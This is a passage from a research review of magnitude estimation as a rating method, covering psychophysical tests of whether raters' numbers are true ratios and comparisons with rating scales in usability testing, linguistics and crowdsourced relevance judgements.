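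*Cognition and Psychological Scaling* (Boring, 2004) reports 15 short experiments that extended the method, and compares some of the results with magnitude estimation. Judgements of the brightness of colours varied significantly less after training. Training also made ratings of how attractive web pages looked more sensitive than magnitude estimates, and this is the closest this research comes to judging quality. Training did not remove real differences between people, since participants still varied considerably in how much they valued sums of money.

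However, Boring found that the method worked best with one training trial for every test trial, so half of the rater's work produces no new data. Trained raters were still susceptible to range effects. Training also worked better when the experimenter knew the distances between the training items, not just their order. These distances are easy to measure for tones, but a researcher working with essays or search results might only get experts to agree on an order, and any distances would have to come from another round of human judgement.

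Training also cannot establish which scale is right, because people learned whatever scale the experimenter chose, including the unusual ones. It can give raters a shared convention, which is enough for many purposes, since a researcher who averages ratings mainly needs a 40 from one rater to mean the same as a 40 from another. Moore, who like Boring worked at Carleton University, proposed a different remedy, having a computer do some of the mental work of magnitude estimation.

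### From tones to texts

Order effects occur when people judge text, but the evidence so far suggests that they are smaller. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, reanalysed several sets of judgements by crowd workers. In the largest, workers read 100 machine translations in a row and used a 100-point slider to rate how well each one kept the meaning of a reference translation. They estimated how far each score depended on the one before, after allowing for the quality of the current translation, measured as the average score from at least 15 good workers.

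The table gives the results for each third of the session. A value of 0.04 means that if a worker's last score was one standard deviation higher, the next was 0.04 standard deviations higher.

| Part of the session | Good workers | Moderate workers | Workers rejected for poor quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 0.044 | 0.063 | 0.179 |
| Middle third | 0.032 | 0.034 | 0.173 |
| Last third | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.225 |

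Among workers whose ratings were good enough to keep, the effect was small and shrank as they rated more items. Mathur and colleagues suggest that these workers were still getting used to the scale at first. This is somewhat reassuring about long sessions, at least on a closed scale, and it supports giving people practice items and discarding those scores.

These figures probably understate the problem, because all the workers on a given set saw the translations in the same order. If a good translation raised everyone's score for the next one, it also raised the average that the researchers used to measure quality, so the analysis would miss that part of the effect. A simpler comparison gave a larger figure, with translations scoring 0.18 standard deviations higher after a high-scoring one than after a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers reduced the gap only to 0.12.

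Previous answers also affected either-or judgments, but in the opposite direction, with workers tending to avoid giving the same answer twice in a row. In one task, workers read about two events and said which had happened first. In another, they said whether one sentence followed from another. Among the more accurate workers, having just given an answer lowered the odds of giving it again by about 43 per cent in the first task and 16 per cent in the second. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people expect answers to alternate more than they do, as gamblers do with coin tosses, or that each item looks different in contrast to the last. Pairwise choice may spare raters from maintaining a scale, but each answer can still depend on the one before it.

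In a third kind of task, good workers rated news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of several emotions, and their ratings showed no reliable carry-over. Other ratings came between one anger score and the next, much as Jesteadt and colleagues played tones between pairs. The set of headlines was also small enough that a modest effect could have gone undetected.

The difference in results between tones and texts could have several causes. A tone lasts about a second and the next follows almost at once, while reading takes time and gives raters other things to think about. That might weaken the influence of the previous number, but it should also make the previous item harder to remember. The translation workers used a closed slider marked in quarters. Magnitude estimation has no such marks, so their results may be a poor guide to how raters behave with open-ended numbers. Tones also differ in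 only one respect, whereas one document may be thorough but badly organised and another the reverse. Raters then have to decide how to weigh these qualities before they can say how many times better one document is. Loudness experiments leave out this difficulty, so in that respect they make the task look easier than it is.

As a simple remedy, Mathur and colleagues recommend giving every worker the items in a separate random order, so that the carry-over averages out when enough workers judge each item. In their own data, every worker saw the items in the same order. They warn that this biases the scores of single translations, which makes those scores a poor basis for training automatic metrics, but averages over a whole translation system should be sound.

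## Laboratory tests of whether the numbers are true ratios

The extra recall and arithmetic in magnitude estimation are worthwhile only if the ratios between a rater's numbers can be trusted. At the least, "twice" should mean the same thing every time a rater uses it, and ideally it should mean two times as much. Stevens largely assumed both. In 1996 the mathematical psychologist Louis Narens worked out how to test these assumptions, and he later discussed the theory and its first results in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture* (2006).

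### Narens's two conditions

Most of the experiments use magnitude production, the reverse of magnitude estimation. The experimenter gives a number and the participant produces an item to match it, for instance by turning up a second tone until it seems three times as loud as the first. The participant can later apply another number to the result, forming a chain.

Narens's first condition is commutativity. If a listener doubles the loudness of a tone and then triples the result, the final tone should match the one reached by tripling first and then doubling. The second condition, multiplicativity, is stricter because both final tones should also match the one the listener sets when asked to make the original tone "six times as loud".

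The table shows four imaginary listeners, who all start from a tone with a strength of 10 on some inner scale of loudness.

| What the listener does for "twice", "three times" and "six times" | Twice, then three times | Three times, then twice | Six times at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies by 2, by 3 and by 6 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Multiplies by 2.5, by 4 and by 7 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Adds 10, 15 and 20 | 35 | 35 | 30 |
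| Multiplies by 2, adds 20, multiplies by 6 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The listener who multiplies by 2, 3 and 6 meets both conditions, so a researcher can treat the numbers as true ratios. The one who multiplies by 2.5, 4 and 7 meets only commutativity. This listener's settings still fit a ratio scale, because "twice" always multiplies by the same factor, but that factor is 2.5. Narens proved more generally that if commutativity holds, along with some technical conditions (for example, that a larger number always leads to a louder setting), there is a ratio scale on which each number word multiplies the strength by a fixed factor. If multiplicativity also holds, that factor is the number itself.

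A listener who adds also satisfies commutativity, because 10 + 15 equals 15 + 10. Relabelling the strengths turns these additions into multiplications. If 10 becomes 2, 20 becomes 4 and 30 becomes 8, then adding 10 on the old scale always doubles the number on the new one. Narens therefore treats the two kinds of scale as equivalent. Commutativity shows that a number word stands for a constant step, but not whether people add or multiply to take that step.

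### Loudness

Ellermeier and Faulhammer ran the first test in 2000. Ten people, including the two researchers, adjusted tones starting from 40 or 55 decibels. The reference tone and the adjustable tone alternated until the participant was satisfied, so nobody had to remember a tone for long. This took 37 seconds on average. Each participant made every kind of adjustment 15 times.

Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests, but multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17. Starting at 40 decibels, one typical participant reached 86.5 by doubling and then tripling the loudness, and 86.9 by tripling and then doubling it, but only 81.9 when asked for six times as loud in one step. Among participants who met commutativity, the gap between the two-step and one-step results averaged about 5 decibels, a factor of about 1.4 in loudness if 10 decibels doubles loudness, as Stevens found. Doubling and tripling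 also produced a louder tone than a direct request for "seven times as loud".

The two-step route could have given a different result simply because it has two steps. To check, Ellermeier and Faulhammer had two participants first match the reference tone and then make the match six times as loud. The resulting settings were still lower than those from doubling and tripling.

Other researchers have since repeated the test for brightness, circle size, tone length and the distance between pitches. In these studies, commutativity held for most people but multiplicativity often failed, according to a summary by Ellermeier and Kattner (2026) in *Cross-modal and intra-modal commutativity of magnitude productions*.

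Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to magnitude estimation. Narens meant his theory to cover both tasks, but Ellermeier and Faulhammer doubted that it applies when a rater gives a number to a single item with no reference. People also answer differently in the two tasks. The participant who went from 40 to 81.9 decibels for "six times" raised the tone by 42 decibels, whereas Stevens's rule, which comes from estimates, implies an increase of about 26.

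On the other hand, production is the easier task in the ways that matter most here. Participants could replay both tones, and they had no earlier number to recall, no multiplication to do and no scale to invent. So forgetting can't explain why their "six times" disagreed with their "twice" and "three times". The numbers are unlikely to be closer to true ratios when people also have to remember the last item.

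### Sound against light

Some researchers want raters to score very different things, such as poems and technical reports, on one scale. The closest laboratory test is to ask people to compare sensations from different senses. Ellermeier, Kattner and Raum (2021), in *Cross-modal commutativity of magnitude productions of loudness and brightness*, presented twenty people with a burst of noise together with a grey square on a screen. People adjusted the sound until it seemed, for example, three times as loud as the square was bright, or adjusted the square's brightness relative to the sound in the same way. Each chain of adjustments went from light to sound and back to light, or from sound to light and back to sound, so each condition was tested twice per person.

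Commutativity failed in 7 of the 40 tests, compared with about four failures expected by chance at the researchers' lenient threshold. Multiplicativity failed in 17 of 40, and 14 of the 20 people failed it at least once. The order of the settings was much more dependable, as every participant's average setting rose from "equally strong" to "twice" to "three times". Ellermeier and colleagues concluded that people use a common ratio scale for loudness and brightness, but that researchers should not take the numbers at face value.

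The evidence for a common scale has since become less clear. When Ellermeier and Kattner tested 13 people, commutativity failed in 2 of 26 tests within one sense and in 9 of 26 across the two senses. Passing a test is also weak evidence, because a small study can easily miss a real difference. In a Bayesian analysis of the tests within one sense, commutativity was more than three times as likely as its failure in 10 tests, the reverse was true in 2, and the other 14 were inconclusive. A larger replication, *On cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production for loudness and brightness*, found stronger evidence for commutativity in some people and against it in others, with no clear result for the group.

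One possible explanation is that people judge strength relative to an internal zero, or reference point, that shifts. The psychologist Jürgen Heller reanalysed the 2021 data and estimated that, for all but one participant, the reference point for a sense was higher when the person was adjusting that sense than when it served as the standard. Kohler and Heller, in *About cross-modal commutativity in magnitude production*, also found that the reference point depended on whether the stimulus was being adjusted or served as the standard.

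If a person measures sounds from different starting points, the result can depend on the order of the adjustments. Suppose a light has a strength of 10, and the person measures sounds from 0 when comparing something with a sound, but from 2 when adjusting the sound itself. Making the sound twice as strong as the light gives 2 + 20 = 22, and making the light three times as strong as that sound gives 66. In the other order, the sound ends at 2 + 30 = 32 and the light at 64. The results differ because the extra 2 is tripled in the first case and doubled in the second. If the person first matches the sound to the light and then makes the light six times as strong as the sound, the sound is 12 and the light ends at 72.

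The 2021 results have the same pattern. Where the two orders differed, doubling first usually ended higher, and for about three-quarters of the participants the sixfold step ended higher than either order. But a moving zero can't fully explain the results, because in the loudness experiment a match followed by a sixfold step ended too low. Ellermeier and Kattner acknowledge that the explanation was proposed after the results were known, and suggest testing it by changing people's reference points, for example with background light or noise.

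### Sentences without a zero

Linguists have used magnitude estimation to measure how acceptable sentences sound to native speakers, a task much closer to judging quality than rating loudness is. *A Test of the Cognitive Assumptions of Magnitude Estimation* (Sprouse, 2011) found that commutativity does not hold for these judgements. Sprouse's explanation is that acceptability has no zero point, whereas loudness has a natural one in silence.

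Ratios have no fixed value on a scale without a true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. If three sentences lie at 10, 20 and 30 on a person's inner scale, the third is three times as acceptable as the first when the person counts from 0, but five times as acceptable when counting from 5. If the starting point also shifts between judgements, commutativity fails, as it did in the example with the light and the sound.

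A conference abstract, *Magnitude Estimation and the (non-)Linearity of Acceptability Judgments*, draws on about 20 earlier experiments and reaches the same conclusion. If raters must invent a zero, each rater's ratios should hold only for that rater and that reference sentence. In two versions of an experiment with different reference sentences, the results of the first did not predict those of the second. Raters also tended to score ungrammatical sentences below the reference even when the reference was less acceptable. They seem to have let the category, grammatical or ungrammatical, override the comparison.

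Relevance may suit ratio ratings better than acceptability does, because a document unrelated to the subject is a plausible zero. Overall quality is probably less suitable, because an answer can be misleading enough to be worse than no answer, so it is hard to say where the scale would start.

### Are people judging differences?

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argued that people do not compute ratios even when asked to. *Comparison of Two Theories of "Ratio" and "Difference" Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1980) starts from an ordering test. If one pair of items has strengths 4 and 1 and another has strengths 7 and 3, the first pair has the larger ratio (4 against 2.3), but the second has the larger difference (4 against 3). People who can judge both should rank the first pair higher when asked about ratios and the second higher when asked about differences.

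Birnbaum reanalysed nine experiments in which people had judged both ratios and differences between pairs of items. They had judged the heaviness of weights, the loudness and pitch of tones, the darkness of dot patterns and grey papers, how likeable various adjectives made a person sound, and how far east or west American cities lie. In all nine, the two sets of answers put the pairs in nearly the same order. He concluded that people compare the items by subtraction whether they are asked for ratios or differences.

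People who subtract can still write numbers that look like ratios. In the study of cities, 100 meant "equal" and the examples in the instructions went up to 800, or "eight times". Someone asked how easterly Philadelphia is compared with San Francisco sees that this distance is the largest in the set and picks the largest example, 800. For the reverse question, the distance is the same in the opposite direction, so the person picks the smallest example, 12.5, or "one eighth". Equal distances on the map thus produce equal ratios in the answers, and a ratio model fits the answers well, although it makes no sense to call one city eight times as easterly as another.

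If so, the size of the numbers should depend on the examples, and it does. When the examples for a set of grey papers ran from 25 to 400, the largest average answer was 531, or about 5.3 times the standard. When they ran from 12.5 to 800 for the same papers, it was 735. This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a 40 to mean twice a 20, because different examples in the instructions could have changed the ratio.

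Stanley Rule and Dwight Curtis defended the opposite view, that people do judge both ratios and differences but that their numbers distort the ratios in a regular way. When Birnbaum gave their theory the amount of distortion found in their own experiments, it fitted all nine data sets worse than subtraction did. It could come close only with about twice as much distortion, and the two theories then predict nearly the same answers. With the distortion set that high, the ratio theory did fit the data on likeable adjectives better than subtraction. Birnbaum also accepts that people may judge true ratios of lengths, and he thinks they can judge ratios of differences, such as one distance on a map compared with another, since differences have a natural zero even when the items themselves don't.

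Narens draws a different conclusion from similar evidence. In a 2003 experiment he ran with Ellermeier and Barbara Dielmann, six people made a tone three times as loud and then raised it by a fixed interval of loudness, and also did the two steps in reverse order. In ordinary arithmetic the order matters, because 10 × 3 + 5 is 35 but (10 + 5) × 3 is 45. Yet for four of the six people, both orders ended at about the same level, as if adding an interval and multiplying by three were the same kind of operation. Narens takes this to mean that both belong to one ratio scale, and that the paradox disappears once researchers stop reading "three" as the number 3.

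This is the strongest defence of the method's logic, and Birnbaum's findings do not refute it, because a person who always subtracts in constant steps can also have a consistent scale. But it defends less than Stevens wanted. A researcher can recover a scale after carefully testing each person, usually with many repeated adjustments, but cannot simply collect one number per item and read off the ratios.

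### The arithmetic itself

The mental arithmetic that magnitude estimation requires may also distort judgements. In *Further evidence of the invalidity of the magnitude estimation method*, Masin, Weiss and Brancaccio (2021) asked three groups of people to judge the brightness of a grey disc on a larger square. They varied the light from both the disc and the square, because the square's light changes how bright the disc looks. One group marked a position on a line, another estimated ratios without having to multiply or divide, and the third used magnitude estimation.

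For each brightness of the square, the researchers could draw a curve of judged brightness against the disc's own light. The curves were roughly parallel for people who marked a line and for those who estimated ratios, which suggests that the effects of disc and square simply add. For magnitude estimation the curves spread apart, as if each effect made the other stronger. Masin and colleagues suggest that mental multiplication and division caused the spread, since only the magnitude estimation group had to do them. A researcher could easily mistake the spread for a fact about vision.

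Their comparison is valuable because it separates judging a ratio from doing the arithmetic, which most studies combine. It is still indirect, because they inferred the effect of the arithmetic from the difference between groups. They also had to assume that the parallel curves were correct to call magnitude estimation the biased method. Stevens assumed the reverse when he used magnitude estimates to show that rating scales have unequal steps. A more direct test would do the arithmetic for some magnitude estimation raters, perhaps with a calculator, and check whether their curves became parallel.

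### How literally to read the numbers

A researcher can usually trust the order of the numbers, at least for items that differ clearly. For simple sensations such as loudness, it is plausible that a given number, such as "three times", always stands for the same step in sensation. This is less plausible for comparisons across different kinds of item or for judgements with no natural zero. Even for loudness, few people's "three times" literally means three times. Narens writes that methods which rely on the named number "should be looked upon with incredulity", though he allows that the words may still be useful for communicating how strong something seems.

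Ratings of quality are probably further from true ratios than ratings of loudness are, especially since some raters in usability studies have ignored the request for ratios. If one set of essays averages 40 and another 20, a researcher can reasonably conclude that raters thought the first set better, but not that they thought it twice as good. Researchers can compare gaps more safely by using the logarithms of the ratings. A jump from 10 to 20 then counts the same as a jump from 20 to 40, which is roughly right whether raters multiply or, as Birnbaum thinks, subtract and choose numbers spaced by equal ratios. Geometric-mean normalisation already works this way, since dividing ratings by their geometric mean is the same as subtracting the average logarithm from each rating's logarithm.

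## Magnitude estimation against rating scales in usability testing and linguistics

Magnitude estimates may be useful even if they aren't true ratios. A tester who wants to know which of two programs is easier to use needs scores that reliably show the difference, and a seven-point scale doesn't produce ratios either. Usability testers and linguists have therefore compared the two formats by having the same people, or similar people, rate the same things in both.

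Their papers describe three drawbacks of magnitude estimation. If raters don't understand what a ratio judgement is, the researcher has to spend time training them. If their ratings are noisier, the researcher has to collect more. And if the ratings contain no more information than those on a seven-point scale, there is little reason to choose magnitude estimation, even when raters understand it and answer consistently.

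### Rating the difficulty of software

In a usability test, people try tasks on a piece of software, and many testers ask for a rating after each one. McGee (2004), in *Master Usability Scaling*, recommended magnitude estimation for these ratings. McGee, who worked at Oracle, repeated the usual objections that closed scales hide differences and may have unequal steps. In McGee's version, participants practise on circles or lines, read a definition of usability, and give each task any positive number consistent with their earlier numbers. The tester then normalises the ratings using geometric means. McGee reported that the method had detected differences better than traditional measures in earlier work.

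In the first comparison of magnitude estimation with ordinary rating scales, *A Comparison of Methods for Eliciting Post-Task Subjective Ratings in Usability Testing*, Tedesco and Tullis (2006) collected ratings from more than 1,100 people, each of whom used one format. According to Sauro and Dumas (2009), in *Comparison of Three One-Question, Post-Task Usability Questionnaires*, the moderator of the pilot had difficulty explaining ratio judgements. The main study was remote and had no moderator, so Tedesco and Tullis limited the numbers to between 1 and 100. Participants then treated the scale like any other rating scale, and either ignored the request for ratios or didn't understand it. This is evidence that the task is hard to explain, but it is little evidence of how sensitive the open-ended version is, because nobody in the main study used it.

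Sauro and Dumas tested the open-ended version of magnitude estimation. In their first experiment, six experienced users attempted seven tasks in a supply chain management application, after practising on circles as McGee recommended. After each task they rated its difficulty on two seven-point scales and by magnitude estimation, giving the magnitude estimate aloud to the moderator. Scores from the two methods were closely correlated (0.84), but the differences between tasks were statistically significant only for magnitude estimation.

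That result favours the method, but it comes from six people. It is also hard to check, because the published test statistics imply four tasks and 48 ratings, but six people rating seven tasks can give at most 42. The users had some trouble understanding ratio judgements, especially early in the sessions, and the researchers worried that saying numbers aloud had influenced the users.

For the second experiment, the researchers changed most of what had bothered them. They recruited 26 people, asked for only one rating after each task, and had participants type their magnitude estimates into a form. They replaced the circles with two practice tasks on software. Participants first clicked a search icon. The researchers told them this task had a difficulty of 10, and they rated later tasks in proportion to it. If someone rated a practice task 20, the moderator explained that this meant it was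 twice as difficult as clicking the icon.

The participants did five tasks, such as submitting an expense report, on each of two versions of a travel and expenses application. They watched a demonstration of each task and then did it up to three times, rating it in a different format each time. The formats were a seven-point scale, magnitude estimation, and a slider for mental effort. The slider ran from 0 to 150, with nine labels from "Not at all hard to do" to "Tremendously hard to do" and some room above the last one. Each person could give up to ten ratings in each format. At the end, they filled in a standard ten-question survey on each version.

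One version was clearly harder to use. For example, the first task took an average of 157 seconds on that version and 105 on the other.

| Format | Different answers used per person, in up to ten ratings | Tasks with a significant difference between the versions | Strength of correlation with the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point scale | 3.7 | 4 of 5 | 0.57 |
| Magnitude estimation | 5.3 | 2 of 5 | 0.32 |
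| Mental-effort slider | 9.9 | 4 of 5 | 0.60 |

The seven-point scale and the slider showed a difference between the two versions on every task but one, and on that task people took about as long with either version. To find out how many participants a tester would need, Sauro and Dumas drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes, from 3 to 20 people, and counted how often each format showed a significant difference. With the seven-point scale and the slider, the share of samples showing a difference reached about 80 per cent at 10 to 12 people. With magnitude estimation it levelled off at about 60 per cent, and going from 10 to 20 people helped little.

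The gap is less certain than it looks from these figures. In the test across all sample sizes, only the difference between magnitude estimation and the slider was significant. The paper's discussion, however, says both other methods did significantly better with more than eight people. The correlations with the final survey did not differ significantly. All the samples also came from the same 26 people, so anything unusual about that group affects every sample.

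Most of the magnitude estimates were close to 10, the number for the search icon. Taken literally, a 10 for filing an expense report means that it was as easy as one click, although it took people more than a minute on average. The moderator had the impression that participants were not judging ratios, but Sauro and Dumas call this anecdotal, and they did not ask participants how they chose their numbers. The tasks may also have seemed easy after a demonstration and two attempts. Slider scores also clustered near 10, and two participants volunteered that they had used 10 as a baseline on both scales. Because everyone used all three formats, the researchers could not tell how much the baseline had influenced the slider scores. They suggested repeating the study with a separate group for each format.

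People made little use of magnitude estimation's unlimited scale. They used 5.3 different numbers on average, only slightly more than on the seven-point scale. The slider recorded positions to a thousandth of a point, which inflates its count of different answers, but after rounding to whole numbers the average was still 7.9. So people were willing to make finer distinctions when they could point to a position instead of working out a number. Those distinctions added little, since the slider's lead over the seven-point scale was small enough to be chance. This fits an older rule of thumb that reliability rises quickly as a scale gets more steps, levels off at about seven and hardly improves after eleven. Sauro and Dumas concluded that the slider was perhaps worth its extra burden and that magnitude estimation probably wasn't.

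### Rating how acceptable a sentence sounds

Linguists had higher hopes for magnitude estimation. Many theories of grammar rest on judgements of how acceptable a sentence sounds, and linguists used to make these judgements informally, often about sentences they had written themselves. In *Magnitude Estimation of Linguistic Acceptability*, Bard, Robertson and Sorace (1996) proposed collecting them in experiments using magnitude estimation. They argued that yes/no judgements and scales with a few points lose information that linguistic theories need, and used the method to study fine distinctions such as the choice of auxiliary verb in Italian.

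Keller (2003), in *A Psychophysical Law for Linguistic Judgments*, went further and looked for a power law like the one Stevens had found for loudness. Thirty-four German speakers practised on lines, gave a reference sentence of medium acceptability any number they liked, and judged 48 sentences in proportion to it. The test sentences broke between zero and five rules of German word order. The following curve fitted the averages:

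A = 2.21 − 1.21 × S^0.36

Here A is the acceptability of a sentence relative to the reference sentence, and S is the number of broken rules. Breaking one rule lowers acceptability from 2.21 to 1.00, breaking a second lowers it to about 0.66, and a sentence with five broken rules is near zero. Keller noted that the exponent, 0.36, falls within the range that Stevens reported for sensations. The curve fitted significantly better than a straight line, with a correlation of 0.78 against 0.67 after allowing for its extra parameter.

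However, Keller acknowledges critics who say that a power curve can fit almost any steadily rising or falling set of points within measurement error. The equation also needs the starting value of 2.21, because acceptability has no natural zero. More importantly, nobody in the experiment used a rating scale, so we can't tell from it whether a seven-point scale would have given the same curve.

In *On the Informativity of Different Measures of Linguistic Acceptability*, the German linguists Weskott and Fanselow (2011) tested the claim that magnitude estimates contain more information than scale ratings. They first plotted some of Keller's earlier results on German word order next to ratings that other researchers had collected on a five-point scale, and the two patterns matched closely. They then ran three experiments on word order. A typical pair of sentences differed only in whether the subject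 ("the president") or the object ("the sheik") came first. Both orders are grammatical in German, but the object-first order sounds worse.

In the first two experiments, one group of 48 students gave yes/no judgments of the sentences and rated them on a seven-point scale, in sessions two weeks apart. A second group gave yes/no judgments and magnitude estimates, also two weeks apart. Half of each group started with each format, and the order made no difference. For magnitude estimation, the students practised on lines, then judged every sentence against the same mildly odd reference sentence. In the third experiment, 24 new students used the seven-point scale and magnitude estimation on sentences with three word orders.

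Weskott and Fanselow measured how much of the variation in the scores word order explained. If a format adds noise, this share falls.

| Experiment and analysis | Yes/no | Seven-point scale | Magnitude estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, scores averaged over people | 95% (both groups) | 96% | 98% |
| 2, scores averaged over people | 91% and 83% | 92% | 96% |
| 3, scores averaged over people | not used | 88% | 88% |
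| 3, each person's scores kept separate | not used | 79% | 54% |

Magnitude estimation came out slightly ahead in the first two experiments. Weskott and Fanselow treat the formats as equivalent in both, and say they know of no formal way to compare the percentages of variation captured. They reject the claim that magnitude estimation gives more information, which seems right for differences this small. A seven-point scale already captured over 90 per cent of the variation, so there was little left to gain. They also point out that averages can be finer than the individual answers. Four yes/no answers can average to five different values, and four ratings on a seven-point scale can average to 25.

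The last row provides the evidence that magnitude estimates are noisier. When the researchers averaged over people, individual differences largely cancelled out and the two formats performed equally well. When they kept each person's scores separate, word order explained much less of the variation in the magnitude estimates. Students agreed about which orders were worse but differed in how much worse they rated them, especially the least acceptable order. Neither dividing each number by the reference sentence's number nor geometric-mean normalisation can remove such differences. Weskott and Fanselow suspect that the freedom to use any number is responsible, but they call this speculation. The finding rests on 24 students, and a direct test of whether the two formats responded differently to the least acceptable order fell short of significance. The researchers did not report this analysis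 for the first two experiments, so those cannot confirm the finding.

Fukuda, Goodall and colleagues (2012) address the practical question in *Is magnitude estimation worth the trouble?* An earlier version of their comparison, which Hofmeister (2012) describes in *experimental design for linguists*, used more demanding material than a simple change of word order. It crossed two kinds of question with two positions for the phrase "pictures of". For example, most English speakers find "What do you think pictures of will be on the website?" much worse than "What do you think the website will post pictures of?" Fukuda and colleagues found that magnitude estimation produced more unsystematic variation, which offset any benefit of letting people choose their own numbers. Hofmeister also reports that, in research up to that point, closed scales had matched magnitude estimation for small sets of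 sentence types and had sometimes shown larger effects.

### Giving the same answer twice

None of these studies measured repeat consistency. Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018) measured it for several formats in *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, using 150 pairs of sentences from a linguistics journal. In each pair, one sentence was acceptable and the other unacceptable, according to the published article.

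About 270 people rated the sentences by magnitude estimation, and about 260 others used a five-point scale from "Bad" to "Good". Each person rated 40 sentences and also made 40 pairwise choices. About half of each group then searched for differences between flickering pictures, a task meant to make them forget their answers, and repeated all the judgements in a new order. The answers from the rest allowed a comparison with a different set of people.

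Langsford and colleagues tested whether one sentence in each pair scored significantly higher than the other. The table shows how many of the 150 pairs gave a different result in the second set of judgements than in the first, and how many showed no significant difference the first time.

| Format and analysis | Verdict changed, same people | Verdict changed, new people | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
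| Five-point scale | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Magnitude estimation, logarithms | 18 | 28 | 44 |
| Magnitude estimation, logarithms adjusted for each rater's spread | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| Pairwise choice, matched sentences | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Pairwise choice, random sentences, share of wins | 26 | 27 | 49 |
| Pairwise choice, random sentences, statistical model | 12 | 18 | 31 |

Every changed verdict moved between a clear winner and no clear winner, and none reversed completely. The differences between formats in the number of changed verdicts could be due to chance, but those in the last column could not. The sentence scores from the two sets of judgements correlated highly for every format. Magnitude estimation was less consistent than the five-point scale, and it needed more ratings to reach any given level of consistency. Pairwise choice between matched sentences did best, though on 14 pairs people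 chose the sentence that the linguists had judged to be worse. With the other formats this happened at most twice.

The adjustment for spread subtracts each rater's average logarithm, as geometric-mean normalisation does, then divides by the standard deviation of that rater's logarithms to correct for how widely the numbers range. Normalisation alone could not reconcile the rater who wrote 1, 2, 3 and 4 with the one who wrote 1, 4, 9 and 16. The adjustment for spread makes their scores identical, because the second rater's logarithms are exactly double the first's. In the data from Langsford and colleagues, the adjustment improved agreement between different people much more than it improved one person's agreement with themselves. So much of the noise comes from how people use numbers rather than from what they think of the sentences.

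The adjustment also undermines the reason for using the method. If one rater's fourfold difference and another's sixteenfold difference become the same score, "twice as good" no longer means anything, and the result is at best an interval scale. The adjustment can make magnitude estimates more consistent, but it discards the ratios, and the adjusted scores still left more pairs undecided than the five-point scale did.

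By 2019 this had become a common view among linguists who run experiments. Dillon and Wagers (2019), in *Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory*, write that the various formats generally give the same order for many contrasts between sentences. The practical guide *Acceptability Ratings in Linguistics* covers only rating scales, partly because participants find them easy to understand.

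### Better training and better reference items

Defenders of magnitude estimation can reply that the researchers taught it badly. Sauro and Dumas raise this possibility themselves, because the method has worked well elsewhere. Crowd workers have since used it with some success to judge search results. Sauro and Dumas suggest that more training, or a clearer explanation of what "twice as difficult to use" means, might have helped, though it would have made sessions longer. The training in their second experiment was more relevant than in the first, and the ratings still clustered. But they also changed the baseline and the number of participants, so we can't tell from the two experiments what effect the training had.

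Langsford and colleagues made people practise magnitude estimation on lines, with feedback after every answer. The reference line was set at 100, and nobody could move on until their estimate was within 30 of the right answer, so everyone who finished could produce roughly correct ratios for length. Their ratings of sentences were still less consistent than those of people who had used five buttons with no practice. They probably had trouble applying ratios to acceptability, rather than misunderstanding the instructions. Sprouse's test of commutativity also failed for acceptability.

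No one in these studies received feedback on their ratings of the sentences or software tasks themselves. Constrained scaling, the training method that made people's ratings of tones and colours more alike, might help here too, but researchers would first need agreed scores for a set of training sentences.

The other possible cause is a poor reference item. McGee also had participants rate two login pages, one clear and one deliberately awkward, so that testers could compare results from different studies. McGee put these at the end of the session, thinking that reference tasks at the start would act as anchors and make the ratings less sensitive. Sauro and Dumas put a reference task first, to leave room for lower numbers, and the ratings bunched around it. Their reference task was also a single click, far easier than any of the real tasks. If comparisons between very different items are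 less accurate, as experiments with tones suggest, a task of medium difficulty would have worked better.

The linguists used middling reference items, and Langsford and colleagues kept theirs at the top of the screen, so nobody had to remember it. Their magnitude estimates were still less consistent than the ratings, so forgetting the reference can't be the main source of noise in that study. A visible reference may well reduce the noise, but none of these comparisons included a version without one, so we can't tell by how much.

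The choice of reference sentence matters too, since results with one reference did not predict results with another. One possible reason, which Weskott and Fanselow cite from Sprouse, is that reading the same sentence repeatedly affects how people process the others. Using each sentence as the reference in turn would even this out, but with 24 sentences each rater would have to make 552 judgements, which Weskott and Fanselow doubt is feasible.

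The linguist Sam Featherston proposed a different fix, which Hofmeister calls "thermometer judgments". Raters see two reference sentences, a poor one scored 20 and a good one scored 30, and score every other sentence above, below or between them. Like the freezing and boiling points on a thermometer, the two references set the scale's position and the size of its units, so raters don't need a zero point or ratios. Raters can still use any number, which keeps the open-ended scale that attracted Bard and colleagues. None of the comparisons above tested Featherston's method directly.

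Time is harder to judge because few of these researchers measured it. In the study by Langsford and colleagues, people who did one round of magnitude estimation and pairwise choices took 31 minutes on average, against 21 for those who used the five-point scale and made a different set of pairwise choices. Part of the extra ten minutes was spent practising with lines. Among those who did everything twice, the gap was only five minutes, 38 against 33, so most of the extra time may be needed only at the start. These averages cover whole sessions with different pairwise tasks, so they don't show how long a single magnitude estimate takes.

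## Large crowdsourcing studies of search results, factual claims and generated text

Many of the comparisons on software and sentences involved fewer than fifty raters. Researchers who evaluate search engines use far more, because they need relevance judgements for thousands of documents and already pay crowd workers to make them. Their studies are the strongest evidence for magnitude estimation. People with a few minutes' practice, writing whatever numbers they liked, ranked documents in much the same order as expert judges.

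### Fifty thousand relevance scores

In the winter of 2014–15, Maddalena and colleagues collected more than 50,000 scores from 1,481 crowd workers for 4,269 documents. These were the top results that search systems had returned for 18 topics in TREC, a long-running series of evaluation exercises. Workers could judge one batch of eight documents per topic. About 30 per cent did a single batch, and fewer than 1 per cent did all 18.

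TREC's assessors had already marked 3,881 of these documents as relevant or not relevant. Six master's students in information studies had also graded 805 of them as not relevant, marginally relevant, relevant or highly relevant. The table shows how often the magnitude estimates put two documents in the same order as these expert judges did.

| Pair of documents | Same order in the magnitude estimates |
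|---|---|
| Highly relevant and not relevant (students) | 92% |
| Relevant and not relevant (students) | 82% |
| Any two documents with different grades (students) | 80% |
| Relevant and not relevant (TREC assessors) | 86% |

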